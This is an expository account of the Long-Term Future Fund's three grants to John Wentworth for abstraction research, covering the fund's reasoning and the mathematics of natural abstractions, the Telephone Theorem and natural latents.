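# The Long-Term Future Fund's grants for John Wentworth's research on abstraction, 2019–2021

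## The fund, the three grants and the question they paid for

Between November 2019 and December 2021, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) approved three grants totaling $115,000 for John Wentworth's research on abstraction. The LTFF is a donor-supported fund that makes mostly small grants to people and projects that aim to improve humanity's long-term prospects. Wentworth was an independent researcher who worked outside any institution, lived on grants and set his own agenda. He worked on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that pursue what people actually want. He was betting that a mathematical account of how high-level concepts arise from low-level physics would make the problem easier.

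The grants were small, but outsiders can easily follow the case because the fund's managers published their reasons, Wentworth wrote about living on grants and posted his results as he went, and other people later worked through the mathematics. It is harder to tell whether the money was well spent, partly because it can take years to find out whether theory of this kind is useful.

### The fund

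The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) is one of the EA Funds, a group of donor funds that were still part of the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2020. In a public question-and-answer session that December, the LTFF said its main aim was to reduce global catastrophic risks, especially those from advanced AI and pandemics. Five volunteers chose its grants at the time: Matt Wage, Helen Toner, Oliver Habryka, Adam Gleave and Asya Bergal. Gleave and Bergal had joined that year because the fund wanted more people who could judge AI safety research. By spring 2021, Bergal chaired a regular team of three, with Gleave and Habryka, and the fund was trying out temporary "guest managers". One of them, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), evaluated both of Wentworth's later grants.

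The managers scored applications separately and then discussed them. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* report describes the process in early 2019 as "a mixture of independent voting and consensus discussion". The fund's *November 2020* report used the average manager score to measure an application's quality. Its *May 2021* report records that, of six managers, four gave Wentworth's second grant the highest possible score, one gave it a lower score and one did not score it.

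After each round the fund published a payout report, which listed the grants and briefly explained most of them. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* report, the manager most excited about a grant usually wrote its explanation, and by late 2020 the fund was showing its reports to grantees before publishing them. So a payout report gives the case for a grant roughly as its keenest supporter saw it. Many of the explanations include doubts, some of them serious, but the writer had already decided in favour of the grant.

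The Long-Term Future Fund's September 2020 report argued that the fund had an advantage in supporting lone researchers, because individual donors can't easily find and pay them and large grantmakers such as Open Philanthropy were less active in small grants. In a survey that year, some of the fund's donors said they would prefer grants to established, reputable institutions. Donors rated their likelihood of recommending the fund at 6.5 on a scale from 1 to 10, though some gave low scores only because their friends had no interest in the long-term future.

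The fund grew quickly over the period. The grants in its reports total about $1.76 million for 2019, about $1.39 million for 2020 and roughly $4.7 million for 2021. Part of the new money came from larger backers, including $675,000 from the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, *July 2021*, 2021). In the last months of 2021 the fund accepted 54% of the applications that passed a first screening.

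### The three grants

Wentworth left a job as a data scientist in late 2018. He writes in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021) that he tried several things over the following year before settling on alignment, and that he got his first grant in late 2019.

| Payout | Amount | Stated purpose | Length | Evaluator | Who paid | Share of round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
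| 22 November 2019 | $30,000 | A theory of abstraction for embedded agency, using real-world systems for feedback | Not stated | Oliver Habryka | LTFF | 6.4% |
| 2 April 2021 | $35,000 | Tools to test the natural abstraction hypothesis | At least six months, by Wentworth's plan | Evan Hubinger | LTFF | 2.1% |
| Late 2021 | $50,000 | General research | Six months | Evan Hubinger | A private donor, on the LTFF's recommendation | 2.2–2.4% |

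Habryka (2019) gave two totals for the first round, $466,000 and $471,000. The fifteen grants on the list sum to the lower figure, and Wentworth's share rounds to 6.4% with either. In *December 2021*, Bergal, Habryka and colleagues (2021) also gave two totals for the last round, $2,081,577 and $2,123,577, and left it unclear whether these include $110,000 that the fund had referred to private donors. Wentworth's $50,000 was part of that $110,000, so his share of the round is given as a range. Both later grants were larger than the first but made up a much smaller share of their rounds, because the rounds had grown. The first grant was almost exactly the average size for its round, while the second was a little over half the average for its own.

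The third grant went to a private donor because of charity rules. The managers thought that "general research" might include work outside what a charitable fund could pay for, though they expected to make similar grants themselves in future. That leaves $65,000 of the $115,000, or 57%, as the LTFF's own money, and about 0.8% of everything its reports list for the three years. (A further $45,000 in the last round went to an apprentice of Wentworth's and is not in these sums.)

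More than sixteen months passed between the first payout and the second. Spread over that time, the first grant of $30,000 comes to about $1,800 a month. The Long-Term Future Fund's April, September and November 2020 reports list no grant to Wentworth, and their one anonymous grant went to a PhD student, which he was not. An unlisted grant is also unlikely, since the grants in the three reports total $1,387,550 and the fund put its spending for all of 2020 at $1.4 million. Wentworth doesn't say in his account how he supported himself between the payouts. He may have had savings, other work or another funder, but these sources don't show which.

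The three grants total $115,000, but the research may well have cost more, because one year's funding is unaccounted for. Some of the work that impressed the managers in 2021 dates from that year, so the fund can't simply take credit for it. The figures for 2021 match more closely. In November, Wentworth expected to make about $90,000 that year, and the year's two grants total $85,000, though part of the second may have paid for work in 2022.

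The count of three may be too low. The fund made public reports optional for grantees during 2021, so payout reports from then on may omit some grants. EA Funds' *Grants Database*, which has 1,591 entries for 2017 to 2025, is the other place to check for them.

### What abstraction means here

The first grant was for a theory of abstraction "for embedded agency". Embedded agency is the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about and smaller than it. It belongs to agent foundations, theoretical research on what it is for a system to have goals, beliefs and plans. Textbook decision theory tends to put the agent outside its problem, like a chess player looking down on the board. But a robot in a kitchen is part of the kitchen. Its computer contains far fewer atoms than the kitchen does, so it cannot store the position of every atom and has to work from summaries that leave nearly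 everything out. A theory of embedded agents therefore needs some account of which details an agent can ignore.

A sealed box of gas illustrates the idea. A full description would give the position and velocity of every molecule, but someone across the room can predict how the gas will behave from its total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box. The other details don't help at that distance. Wentworth sketched the physical reason in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), using balls that bounce around a box. Every collision magnifies any small uncertainty about where the balls are, so after enough collisions an observer knows nothing about the starting arrangement except the quantities that collisions conserve.

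An abstraction, in this sense, is a summary of a system that keeps only the information relevant far away from it. In symbols, let X be the full low-level state of the system, Y anything far away, and f(X) the summary. The summary is good enough when

P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)),

which says that someone who already has the summary learns nothing more about Y from the details. "Far away" can mean distance in space, but it can also mean later in time, as with the gas.

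The equation holds trivially if f(X) is X itself, because the "summary" then keeps everything. The interesting question is how small f(X) can be. For a gear in a gearbox, it can be one number, the angle of rotation, although the gear consists of an enormous number of jostling atoms. Similarly, an electrical engineer replaces all the molecular motion in a resistor with the rule that voltage equals current times resistance.

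### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The second grant paid for work on the much bolder hypothesis that the world is full of cases like the gas and the gear, and that many kinds of minds find the same ones. Wentworth split the hypothesis into three parts and matched each with a kind of experiment.

The first part, which he called abstractability, is that for most physical systems, the information relevant far away fits into a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system has. One could test this by simulating a realistic system in fine detail and measuring how much information survives at a distance. There is already informal evidence for it. Billions of things could conceivably affect the speed of a sled on a slope, yet an experimenter who controls perhaps a dozen of them gets the same speed every time. In slides for a talk at the Topos Institute, a mathematics research organisation,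 Wentworth argued that something like this must hold quite often for science to work as it does.

The second part, human-compatibility, is the claim that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. The same simulations could be used to test it, by checking whether their results look familiar to a person. This part could fail even where abstractability holds. "Tree" is a promising candidate, since trees resemble one another whatever anyone thinks of them. "Justice" looks less promising, because human instincts and the history of particular societies may have shaped the concept more than any regularity in the world did.

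The last part, convergence, is the claim that a wide variety of cognitive architectures, including brains and artificial neural networks, learn approximately the same summaries. The claim is about what happens inside a system, so two systems that made identical predictions using different summaries would count against it. A test would train a system in a simulated world whose abstractions the experimenter already knows, then look for those abstractions inside the system. Wentworth thought this part would ideally come down to proving theorems, but he admitted that he did not yet know what the theorems should be.

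In 2021 nobody could run these experiments properly. Computing by brute force the information that survives at a distance means averaging over every possible value of all the noisy variables in between, which is impractical for all but the smallest systems. This is why the grant was worded to pay for *tools*. Wentworth planned to find faster algorithms first, use them on simulated systems, train models on those systems, and use the experiments and theorems to correct each other. The distant goal was a kind of thermometer for abstractions, an algorithm that could take any environment and output its natural concepts in a standard form. The final test of the hypothesis would be whether the algorithm returned recognisable human concepts when applied to the real world.

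The plan describes that final test more clearly than the steps leading to it. It doesn't define how few dimensions count as "low-dimensional" or how similar counts as "approximately the same". One reader who later reviewed *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* called the project very worthy but complained that it was hard to tell what would make the testing a success or a failure. That vagueness is forgivable at the start of a research project, but it makes the results harder to judge.

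### Why the answer would matter for alignment

People care about trees, cars and other people, not about arrangements of particles as such, so a designer who wants to tell a machine what people value has to translate between the two kinds of description. If the hypothesis is true, the machine will probably have done most of that translation already while learning to predict the world.

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth considered the most hopeful implication of this idea, that deep learning might produce an aligned AI with more data and computing power but no breakthrough in safety. He put the chance at about 10%.

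The estimate has two steps. First, a powerful system that learns only by predicting its data has to form a simple internal representation of human values. Image-recognition networks already do this for trees. Values are harder, since they are a property of people, who are themselves high-level objects, but Wentworth still gave this step about 70%. Second, further training with labels or rewards has to make the system act on that representation, which he gave only 10–20%. The system will have learned other concepts that fit the training signal at least as well, such as what people *say* they value, and training may make it act on one of those instead. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 7–14%, in line with his overall figure.

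Even if the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, alignment could still fail, because a machine can have the right concept without acting on it. The better argument for studying the hypothesis is that researchers could deliberately use the answer, if the research could produce one. If concepts do converge, they can search a trained model for the concept they want and try to build its goals around that. If concepts don't converge, a model that seems to understand "harm" during training may mean something else by it in a new situation, and a safety plan that assumes a shared concept would be based on a mistake.

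## Why the grants were made, and how Wentworth describes getting them

The fund published no more than a page of reasons for the three grants, mostly about the second. In his own, much longer account of getting funded, Wentworth also explains what he understood the managers to be looking for.

### The case for each grant

Oliver Habryka explained the 2019 grant in two sentences. Wentworth had recently attended the MIRI Summer Fellows Program, where he proposed research directions that excited MIRI's researchers. Several alignment researchers had given him strong testimonials. He had also been posting his ideas on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of AI alignment, where well-regarded researchers had engaged with them and liked them. Habryka called that reception one of the main reasons for the grant. He didn't name the researchers or say what he thought of a theory of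 abstraction.

Habryka meant to publish fuller reasons within a few weeks. In *Long-Term Future Fund*, a copy of the writeups posted for public discussion, Habryka (2019) noted that some of them reflected the team's consensus more than usual. By April 2020 the pandemic had disrupted his plans and he was cutting back his time on the fund. In that month's report, Long-Term Future Fund (2020), he gave only about a 40% chance that he would write longer explanations for the April round or the next one, and he was not referring to the earlier round that included Wentworth. Neither the discussion under the 2019 writeups nor the fund's two later writeups on Wentworth contains a longer case for the first grant, so Habryka probably never published one.

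Evan Hubinger explained the second grant from both an inside view, his own judgement of the research, and an outside view, based on track record and other people's opinions. On the inside view, he expected a better understanding of abstraction to help researchers work out what happens inside trained models. He also thought it mattered a great deal for safety strategy whether alignment might happen by default, the possibility Wentworth had explored in Hubinger's favourite of his posts. But he wrote in the Long-Term Future Fund's May 2021 report that he didn't expect Wentworth's analysis to change his mind much on that question, even though the project was meant to test the hypothesis behind alignment by default. He seems to have expected more from what researchers would learn about models than from the test of the hypothesis.

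The outside view rested on Hubinger, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, who were all very positive about Wentworth's work and wanted it to continue. All three were MIRI researchers, a group Hubinger argued was a good reference class for judging agent foundations. But a year earlier the Long-Term Future Fund had called MIRI itself hard to evaluate, partly because much of its public work fits no existing discipline. If outsiders can't easily tell whether MIRI's research is good, MIRI's approval of a similar project doesn't help them much. The 2019 grant had also relied on MIRI's enthusiasm. The endorsements are good evidence that specialists in this kind of theory valued the work, but weaker evidence that someone with a different idea of what alignment needs would have agreed.

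Hubinger added that he would have supported Wentworth even if the project hadn't excited him. Researchers who have shown they can do good work should get "a sort of tenure", he argued, so they feel comfortable pursuing ideas that other people don't find exciting. He used the same argument in that round for a $3,273 grant to David Reber. He had mixed feelings about Reber's project, but Reber would be working with Michael Cohen, who had a strong record in AI safety.

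The tenure argument makes sense in a field where funders can easily be wrong about which ideas matter. It also relies heavily on the earlier judgement that someone's past work was good. For Wentworth, Hubinger supported that judgement by citing *Alignment By Default* and other posts he had read and liked. He didn't mention a theorem, an experiment, or anything specific that the first grant had produced. A funder willing to pay for almost any project by the same person also has less reason to look closely at how the last one went.

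Adam Gleave had described renewals differently in the Long-Term Future Fund's December 2020 question-and-answer session. He said the fund took chances on first grants, so it tended to set a higher bar for renewals and evaluated the applicant's past work in detail. The two descriptions are compatible if "tenure" is what a researcher earns by clearing that bar. But the public can't check how Wentworth cleared it, because the fund published only Hubinger's short summary. The managers also didn't formally forecast what a grant would achieve. Habryka said in the same session that they had sometimes noted informally what would convince them a grant had been a good idea, but had no set process for doing so.

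Four of the five managers who scored Wentworth's second grant gave it the maximum. In December 2020 the scale ran from −5 to +5, with 0 for no impact, and an application needed an average of 2.5. If the same rules applied the following spring, even the lowest possible fifth score would have left the average at (20 − 5) / 5 = 3, still above the threshold. Hubinger was therefore far from the only enthusiastic manager, but the scores are still predictions, and the managers presumably based them on much the same application, posts and references.

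For the third grant, in late 2021, Hubinger wrote that Wentworth's work had consistently impressed him and that he thought Wentworth was experienced enough for open-ended research. He didn't discuss whether Wentworth had built the tools that the second grant was for. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues wrote that all the writeups had become shorter because the fund was making more grants and its managers had little time, so the brevity probably doesn't mean much. Still, the projects had become less specific with each grant, from a theory to a set of tools to "general research". The fund's confidence in Wentworth had grown over the same period, and by the third grant it was relying on its judgment of him rather than on a specific plan.

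### The apprentice

The same round included a $45,000 grant that depended even more directly on Wentworth's reputation. It paid Aysajan Eziz, a business-school academic in Canada with a doctorate in operations research, for a nine-month apprenticeship with Wentworth. Habryka admitted he had little information on Eziz, but recommended the grant because he thought Wentworth's research was among the most promising in alignment and wanted more people working on it.

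In *The Apprentice Experiment*, Wentworth (2021) argued that research on problems nobody yet understands takes many skills at once, and that searching for people who already have them all gets hard very quickly as the number of skills grows. If one person in ten has each of three unrelated skills, only one in a thousand has all three, while training someone in three skills takes roughly three times as long as training them in one. Many of the skills are also hard to put into words, so Wentworth thought an apprentice would learn them best by working beside someone who has them. He had planned to pick someone almost at random from a shortlist, to find out whether the method worked on people who weren't obviously exceptional. Instead he took on Eziz, who had posted an open request for an apprenticeship.

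Wentworth chose no measure of success in advance because he expected a good result to be obvious, but it wasn't. When a reader later asked how the experiment had gone, he replied that the plan had been for Eziz to practise on hard problems outside alignment, but that this had never "properly got going". He blamed some of his own choices, saying he had given Eziz too much freedom over what to work on and had taught technical material before the more basic habit of thinking in concrete examples.

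The grant still benefited Wentworth's later teaching. He wrote that he had tested with Eziz about half the exercises in *MATS Models*, his account of training new alignment researchers in summer 2022. But the grant was meant to produce a researcher, and Wentworth's reply doesn't mention any alignment research by Eziz.

### The managers' doubts about working alone

Some managers backed Wentworth strongly despite having doubts about independent research in general. Gleave wrote in the Long-Term Future Fund's September 2020 report that he set a fairly high bar for it because he believed most people are more productive in a research organisation. In the December session he said some of his colleagues disagreed and thought independent researchers tended to be more productive, since academic and industry labs have bad incentives.

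One participant, Linda Linsefors, objected that the founders of the existing AI safety organisations had had no mentors in the field either. She also said there were far too few jobs for everyone who wanted to help. Asya Bergal agreed, and gave the shortage of jobs as one of her reasons for funding independent work. Gleave was happy to fund people until an organisation could hire them. He was much less keen on large numbers of people working alone for years, though he said flourishing communities of independent researchers might change his mind.

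In the same round as Wentworth's second grant, Gleave recommended $60,000 for another independent researcher, Adam Shimi, and listed what had reassured him. Shimi had research experience from a PhD, Hubinger was mentoring him for about an hour a week, and he wanted to join an organisation eventually. Wentworth doesn't fit this description well, since he never went to graduate school and regarded setting his own agenda as one of the best things about the job. But he did have a body of work that other researchers read. The published scores are anonymous, so it isn't clear whether that was enough for Gleave.

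Daniel Eth, a temporary manager that spring, described three pitfalls of long-term independent research when he recommended a third grant for Tegan McCaslin, who worked on AI forecasting. He meant the list for other independent researchers too.

He worried most about research that drifts away from the concerns of its field and ends up with little value. The managers had some reason to think Wentworth had avoided this, since Garrabrant and Demski cared about his questions and Hubinger could explain why the answers mattered for strategy. But as Wentworth himself stressed, people working on alignment in 2021 didn't agree on the field's main concerns. He had stayed close to the concerns of agent foundations, which is only one part of the field.

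Eth also worried about weak feedback on particular projects and on a researcher's skills. His remedy was to share unfinished work more widely, which Wentworth already did by publishing most of his research on the Alignment Forum and its sister site LessWrong. He got plenty of reaction from readers, but readers can like a theory that is wrong, and only proofs and experiments can correct that. The first grant's stated purpose had included using real-world systems for "a tight feedback loop", yet in *The Apprentice Experiment* Wentworth described alignment as a problem that lacks good feedback loops.

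Eth's last concern was that McCaslin's research had received less attention than it deserved, partly because she had no organisation to circulate it. Wentworth hardly had this problem. The fund's May 2021 report credited him with influencing top AI safety researchers, and the managers had clearly read his posts.

Wentworth later came closer to Gleave's view, at least about beginners. After working with Eziz and then with small teams in 2022, he concluded that people stay far more focused when about three of them work full-time on the same problem in the same room.

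### Wentworth's advice to applicants

In late 2021, Wentworth described life as a grantee in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*. He was 29 and expected to make roughly $90,000 that year. He liked the pay and how little paperwork there was. Each grant application took him about a day, and he usually had an answer in about a month. He called the LTFF the best funder for this kind of work, but warned that his advice was speculative and that nobody at the fund had endorsed it.

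Most of the work comes before the application, so the single day is a little misleading. Wentworth argued that alignment had no shared framework, much like optics before Newton, so a researcher has to spend a lot of time explaining why a problem matters and why a method might work. He told newcomers to read what others had tried, draw on knowledge that others in the field lacked, and post their reasoning with plenty of examples. His ideas had come partly from systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory. Once this reasoning is public, the application mostly summarises it. His first grant had taken him about a year to get, though he guessed that someone with his background and a clear aim could do it in a few months.

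Wentworth's main advice is that applicants should be able to say what the most important problems in alignment are and how they plan to solve them. He took these two questions from the mathematician Richard Hamming, who used to annoy colleagues at Bell Labs by asking why they weren't working on the most important problems in their fields. Wentworth thought the most common mistake among newcomers was to have no answer. He guessed that a large majority of those who could answer clearly got funding, but stressed that there were other ways to get it.

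He also passed on a rough model from Habryka of how people get alignment grants. An applicant usually needs at least one of three things:

1. an application that clearly shows an understanding of the alignment problem and a real strategy, which is rare
2. a reference from someone the managers know and trust
3. public writing that shows the same understanding and strategy

Wentworth expected the third route, posting, to be the main one for newcomers. The fund's writeups on him support the second and third routes. Habryka cited testimonials and forum posts in 2019, and Hubinger cited colleagues and posts in May 2021. The fund didn't praise the application itself in any of the three writeups. The two routes overlap because, as Wentworth pointed out, posting is how a newcomer gets to know the people who can later vouch for them. His references and the reception of his posts are therefore not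 fully separate evidence.

Other grants also fit the model. In April 2020 Habryka recommended funding Tushant Jha, who had published little, based mostly on references. Examples of the first route are harder to find, but a $2,491 grant to Marc-Everin Carauleanu in May 2021 comes close. The managers barely knew him and he had little record in AI safety, but Hubinger liked his proposal and was impressed after talking to him.

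This account comes from a successful applicant, and the replies to the post included a counterexample. A researcher whom Wentworth calls Steve had blogged about his own ideas for about a year before he applied to the LTFF. The fund rejected him but sent advice, which he found hard to follow while working full-time. Someone passed his application around, and another funder offered him a grant a few months later. He had kept his job throughout and had initially hoped only to make minor contributions, whereas Wentworth's post was for people with bigger ambitions.

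Other readers worried that some people might follow the advice too eagerly. One, who had once wanted the lifestyle himself, warned that some people lack the savings to take such a risk. An older independent researcher pointed out that the forum's regulars prefer certain problems and styles of research, so a good idea from outside may get no response. This matters for the grants because Habryka had treated a warm reception on the forum as evidence of quality. Another reader argued that people learn research much faster with a supervisor, even one outside AI safety, and that the field should become more like an ordinary academic discipline whose quality others can measure.

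Wentworth discussed the standard for funding when a newcomer asked how to tell whether he was suited to the work. Wentworth had recently compared notes with Hubinger. They disagreed a lot about what matters most in alignment and expected to rank applications very differently, but thought they would mostly agree on which ones deserved any money at all. In Wentworth's view, money was so plentiful that a project only needed *some* plausible account of how it could be valuable. Their disagreement makes it less likely that Hubinger backed Wentworth simply because they thought alike. The low bar also means that getting a grant in 2021 was a fairly weak sign of quality, and that the four top scores are better evidence of the managers' opinion of Wentworth than the grant itself.

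### What happened to the money

Wentworth told potential applicants in 2021 that "We have money" and said the LTFF complained of having too few good projects to fund. Hubinger also wrote that spring that AI safety wasn't very short of funding. But by the end of the year Bergal expected the fund to rely mainly on a few larger funders, because small donors could no longer cover its grants.

Wentworth had changed his mind by 2023, when he wrote in *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* that people who had held off donating to alignment because it had enough money should give now. He also thought that grants for training and recruiting junior people made much less sense for funders than before, which was bad news for readers of his earlier post. He didn't know whether the shortage would last. When a commenter objected that the LTFF still had about $2 million in the bank, the fund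 replied that it was giving out more each month than it received, even after raising its standards for grants.

An appeal for donations eased the shortage. Linch (2023), writing for EA Funds, reported in September that the LTFF had raised about $1.1 million, or about $3.3 million with matching money from Open Philanthropy. Linch no longer considered the fund very short of money for the next six months or so, although it could still make good use of more. In a later appeal, *A Qualitative Case for LTFF Filling Critical Ecosystem Gaps*, the fund again asked donors to support early-stage researchers outside major institutions.

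Wentworth's description of money as plentiful was therefore out of date within two years, and it would be unwise to rely on it in 2026. Grants for this kind of theory haven't disappeared. Demski, one of the researchers who vouched for Wentworth in 2021, described funded work in 2025 and plans for 2026 in *Understanding Trust Project Update*. But Demski was already an established researcher, and a newcomer with a few forum posts may find it much harder to get funding.

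## What the research produced

When the second grant arrived in April 2021, Wentworth had a definition of abstraction, a set of examples and some code that worked on the simplest kind of system. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he named four earlier posts as the project's foundations. One gave the mathematical definition, and the others argued mostly from examples, such as a gear, a sled and balls bouncing in a box. *Alignment By Default*, from 2020, had applied the idea to AI.

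The code handled linear systems, in which each variable is a weighted sum of others plus noise. A table of covariances describes most of the relation between two distant parts of such a system, and standard algebra shows how many separate patterns the table contains. The slides for Wentworth's talk at the Topos Institute, *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, list the strengths of these patterns in one example as roughly 598,000, 121, 0.19 and 0.001. The first is almost 5,000 times as strong as the second, so a single number accounts for nearly all the covariance. The hypothesis predicts results like this, though linear systems are the easy case.

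### The 2021 project

The three planned experiments, on abstractability, human-compatibility and convergence, all required an efficient way to calculate information at a distance. The brute-force method is to solve an integral with one dimension for each noisy variable in between. In general this problem is #P-complete, and computer scientists think #P-complete problems are even harder than NP-complete ones.

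Even writing down the answer takes too much space. Suppose someone wants the probabilities for a hundred small patches of wood in one part of a chair, given the state of some patches in another part. If each patch has ten possible states, the answer includes a probability for each of 10^100 combinations, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Wentworth hoped to get around this by extending his linear code. Most smooth systems look linear up close, just as a short piece of a curve looks straight. He expected to examine a chaotic system one small region at a time, measure how fast neighbouring paths separate there, and use those measurements to work out what information chaos destroys.

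The approach failed early, for a reason he explained that September in his update to *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. A chaotic system moves far from its starting point and later returns very close to it, without ever repeating itself exactly. This movement happens outside the small region, so a local approximation can't capture it. Fast separation alone doesn't make a system chaotic. Two marbles rolling down opposite sides of a hill separate quickly, but nothing scrambles their paths, and an observer can still work out where each one started.

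Without a linear approximation, Wentworth had no promising experiment to run. He had wanted a fast feedback loop between engineering, experiment and theory, much like the one in the 2019 grant's stated purpose. Instead he went back to what he called "glacially slow theorizing" and looked for ideas in statistical mechanics, which already has good summaries of chaotic systems.

### The Telephone Theorem

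Wentworth published the main result on 31 August 2021 in *The Telephone Theorem*, named after the children's game of whispering a message down a line. He had found half of it months earlier but dropped it because it seemed to apply only to systems without randomness. About two and a half months later, while looking at a diagram of nested Markov blankets, he realised that it applied much more widely.

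A Markov blanket is a set of variables that, once known, makes the variables inside it statistically independent of those outside. Successive layers of air around a hot toaster can serve as Markov blankets. Let M₀ be the toaster's state and M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on be the layers, each enclosing the one before. The argument uses mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another.

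1. Anything that layer n+1 reveals about the toaster has passed through layer n. The mutual information with M₀ can therefore fall or stay the same from one layer to the next, but never rise.
2. Mutual information can't be negative. A quantity that never rises and can't go below zero must approach a limit, provided it starts out finite.
3. Near that limit, each further layer loses almost nothing. Whatever information remains must pass from layer to layer almost perfectly.
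4. Perfect passing requires an exact match. There must be a quantity computed from one layer, f(Mₙ), that always equals a quantity computed from the next, g(Mₙ₊₁), and this shared quantity must carry everything the layers reveal about M₀.

The last and least obvious step compares an observer who sees layer n with one who sees layer n+1, each of whom works out probabilities for the state of the toaster. If no information is lost between the layers, the two observers must always reach the same probabilities. Those probabilities are themselves a matching quantity, so at least one always exists.

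A message of two random bits illustrates the difference between the theorem's two cases. At each step, the first bit has a 10% chance of flipping, while the second passes unchanged. After n steps, the first bit differs from its original value with probability p = (1 − 0.8ⁿ)/2 and carries 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits of information about that value.

| Steps | Chance that the first bit is wrong | Information in the first bit | Information in the second bit |
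|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.53 bits | 1 bit |
| 5 | 34% | 0.08 bits | 1 bit |
| 10 | 45% | 0.008 bits | 1 bit |

The total falls from two bits towards one, and the bit that remains is the one that matches exactly at every step. Predictable changes don't destroy information. If a bit flipped every time, the receiver could flip it back, just as someone can correct for air being reliably cooler than the toaster it surrounds.

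The theorem doesn't specify how quickly information is lost. If the first bit had a 0.1% chance of flipping at each step, 0.56 bits of information about it would remain after a hundred steps, and it would take about a thousand steps for that to fall to 0.01. In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a May 2022 interview on the AXRP podcast, Daniel Filan pointed out that the blankets can be packed closely or loosely, so counting them doesn't measure distance. Wentworth agreed that the theorem concerns only the limit. Anyone applying it to an actual room would have to check separately whether the far wall is far enough away.

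An exact match can also emerge gradually. Wentworth imagined cutting two new pieces of string to match an old one, throwing the old one away, and repeating this with every new piece. If each cut adds a random error of about 1 mm, a single string ten rounds later is typically off by about 3 mm, and the error keeps growing. But the average length of all the strings in a round is never off by much more than 1 mm, because independent errors largely cancel, and the averages of successive rounds get closer together. Wentworth suspected that all gradual matches involve averages, but he hadn't proved it.

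He was excited mainly because the theorem suggested a way to avoid the integrals. Finding matching quantities means solving equations, which can be hard but is usually much easier than integrating. The functions f and g would also take far less space than a full table of probabilities.

The theorem is weaker as evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis. It doesn't establish that summaries are small, since it would hold whether three quantities survived or millions. Wentworth connected it to human concepts through his belief that most such concepts summarise information relevant at a distance. The experiments were supposed to test that belief.

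### The second theorem and the September report

During the months when he had set the first result aside, Wentworth worked on the Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem, an older result about when a small summary is enough. Someone who wants to estimate the bias of a coin from a million tosses needs only the number of heads, because the order of the tosses adds nothing. Roughly, the theorem shows that when a summary of fixed size is enough for any amount of data, the probabilities must take a particular form:

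P(x) = h(x) · exp(θ₁f₁(x) + … + θₖfₖ(x)) / Z

Here the f's are features of the data (such as the number of heads), the θ's set how much each feature matters, h is a fixed baseline, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Distributions of this form make up an "exponential family". Examples include the normal and Poisson distributions.

The original theorem was too narrow to cover things like chairs and gases, so Wentworth spent a couple of months generalising it. In his version, if distant parts of a system are independent given a small summary, the whole system has the exponential form, apart from a limited number of exceptional variables. A program could then store a short list of features instead of a huge table. He guessed that the right features would be the matching quantities from the Telephone Theorem, since physicists describe gases using features such as energy and particle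 number. But he wasn't sure how to combine the two theorems, and he had only rough arguments for the general formula he proposed.

Wentworth set out to produce theorems, algorithms, working code and proofs of concept. After six months he had two theorems and a conjecture, and the code still handled only linear systems. But he felt "very close" to the project's first big milestone, a program that would take a detailed simulation and output its natural abstractions. He still had to work out which averages matter, prove or disprove the general formula, find efficient algorithms and test them.

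### From the third grant to natural latents

The third grant paid for six months from late 2021, so it probably ended in mid-2022. By the AXRP interview that May, Wentworth had new theorems that didn't need nested blankets. Blankets had been awkward because the answer depended on how they were drawn. Filan's example was a house that beams *The Simpsons* in one direction and its residents' heart rates in another. The newer approach let Wentworth look for information that many parts of the world share, wherever it had travelled. He also said that the mathematics didn't yet address which kinds of agents would converge on the same abstractions, the part of the hypothesis that matters most for AI.

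He kept replacing the foundations after that. In *The Lightcone Theorem* (2023), he proposed a successor to the Telephone Theorem, which had been his main foundation for about a year and a half. Later that year he and David Lorell, by then his regular collaborator, developed natural latents, which have been the central idea of the research since.

The work on natural latents came after the three grants. In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell thank both the LTFF and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so the LTFF did pay for some of it, presumably through later grants. The 2021 work still contributed an important idea, the kind of quantity identified in the Telephone Theorem. In the simplest exact case, a natural latent exists only when two parts of the world share a matching quantity of this kind and are otherwise independent.

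A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain what it observes, such as the unknown bias of a coin. A latent Λ is *natural* over two observations X₁ and X₂ if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once Λ is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂. In the approximate version, the uncertainty left over, H(Λ | Xᵢ), is at most some small ε.

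The temperature of a gas in a box nearly meets both conditions. A thermometer gives almost the same reading in either half of the box, and once the temperature is known, the detailed motion in one half reveals almost nothing about the motion in the other.

In their first theorem, Wentworth and Lorell show that if one latent mediates between the observations and another is redundant across them, the first determines the second, because information the observations share can only have come through the mediator. In their numerical example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side came up more often in each. The bias mediates exactly, since the flips are independent once it is known. The majority side is nearly redundant, because the two batches almost always agree on it.

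The majorities in the two batches disagree mainly when the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. If every bias is equally likely at first, the bias falls in that range about 6% of the time, and the second batch then leaves up to one bit of doubt about the majority in the first. The exact calculation gives an average doubt of 0.058 bits. The theorem therefore guarantees that the bias determines the majority to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits.

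The translation theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about X₁ and X₂ but may explain them with different latents. Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses that also mediates, exactly when hers is natural. One direction follows from the first theorem. For the other, Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, since each trivially mediates. Alice's latent must then be a function of each observation separately, which is the redundancy condition.

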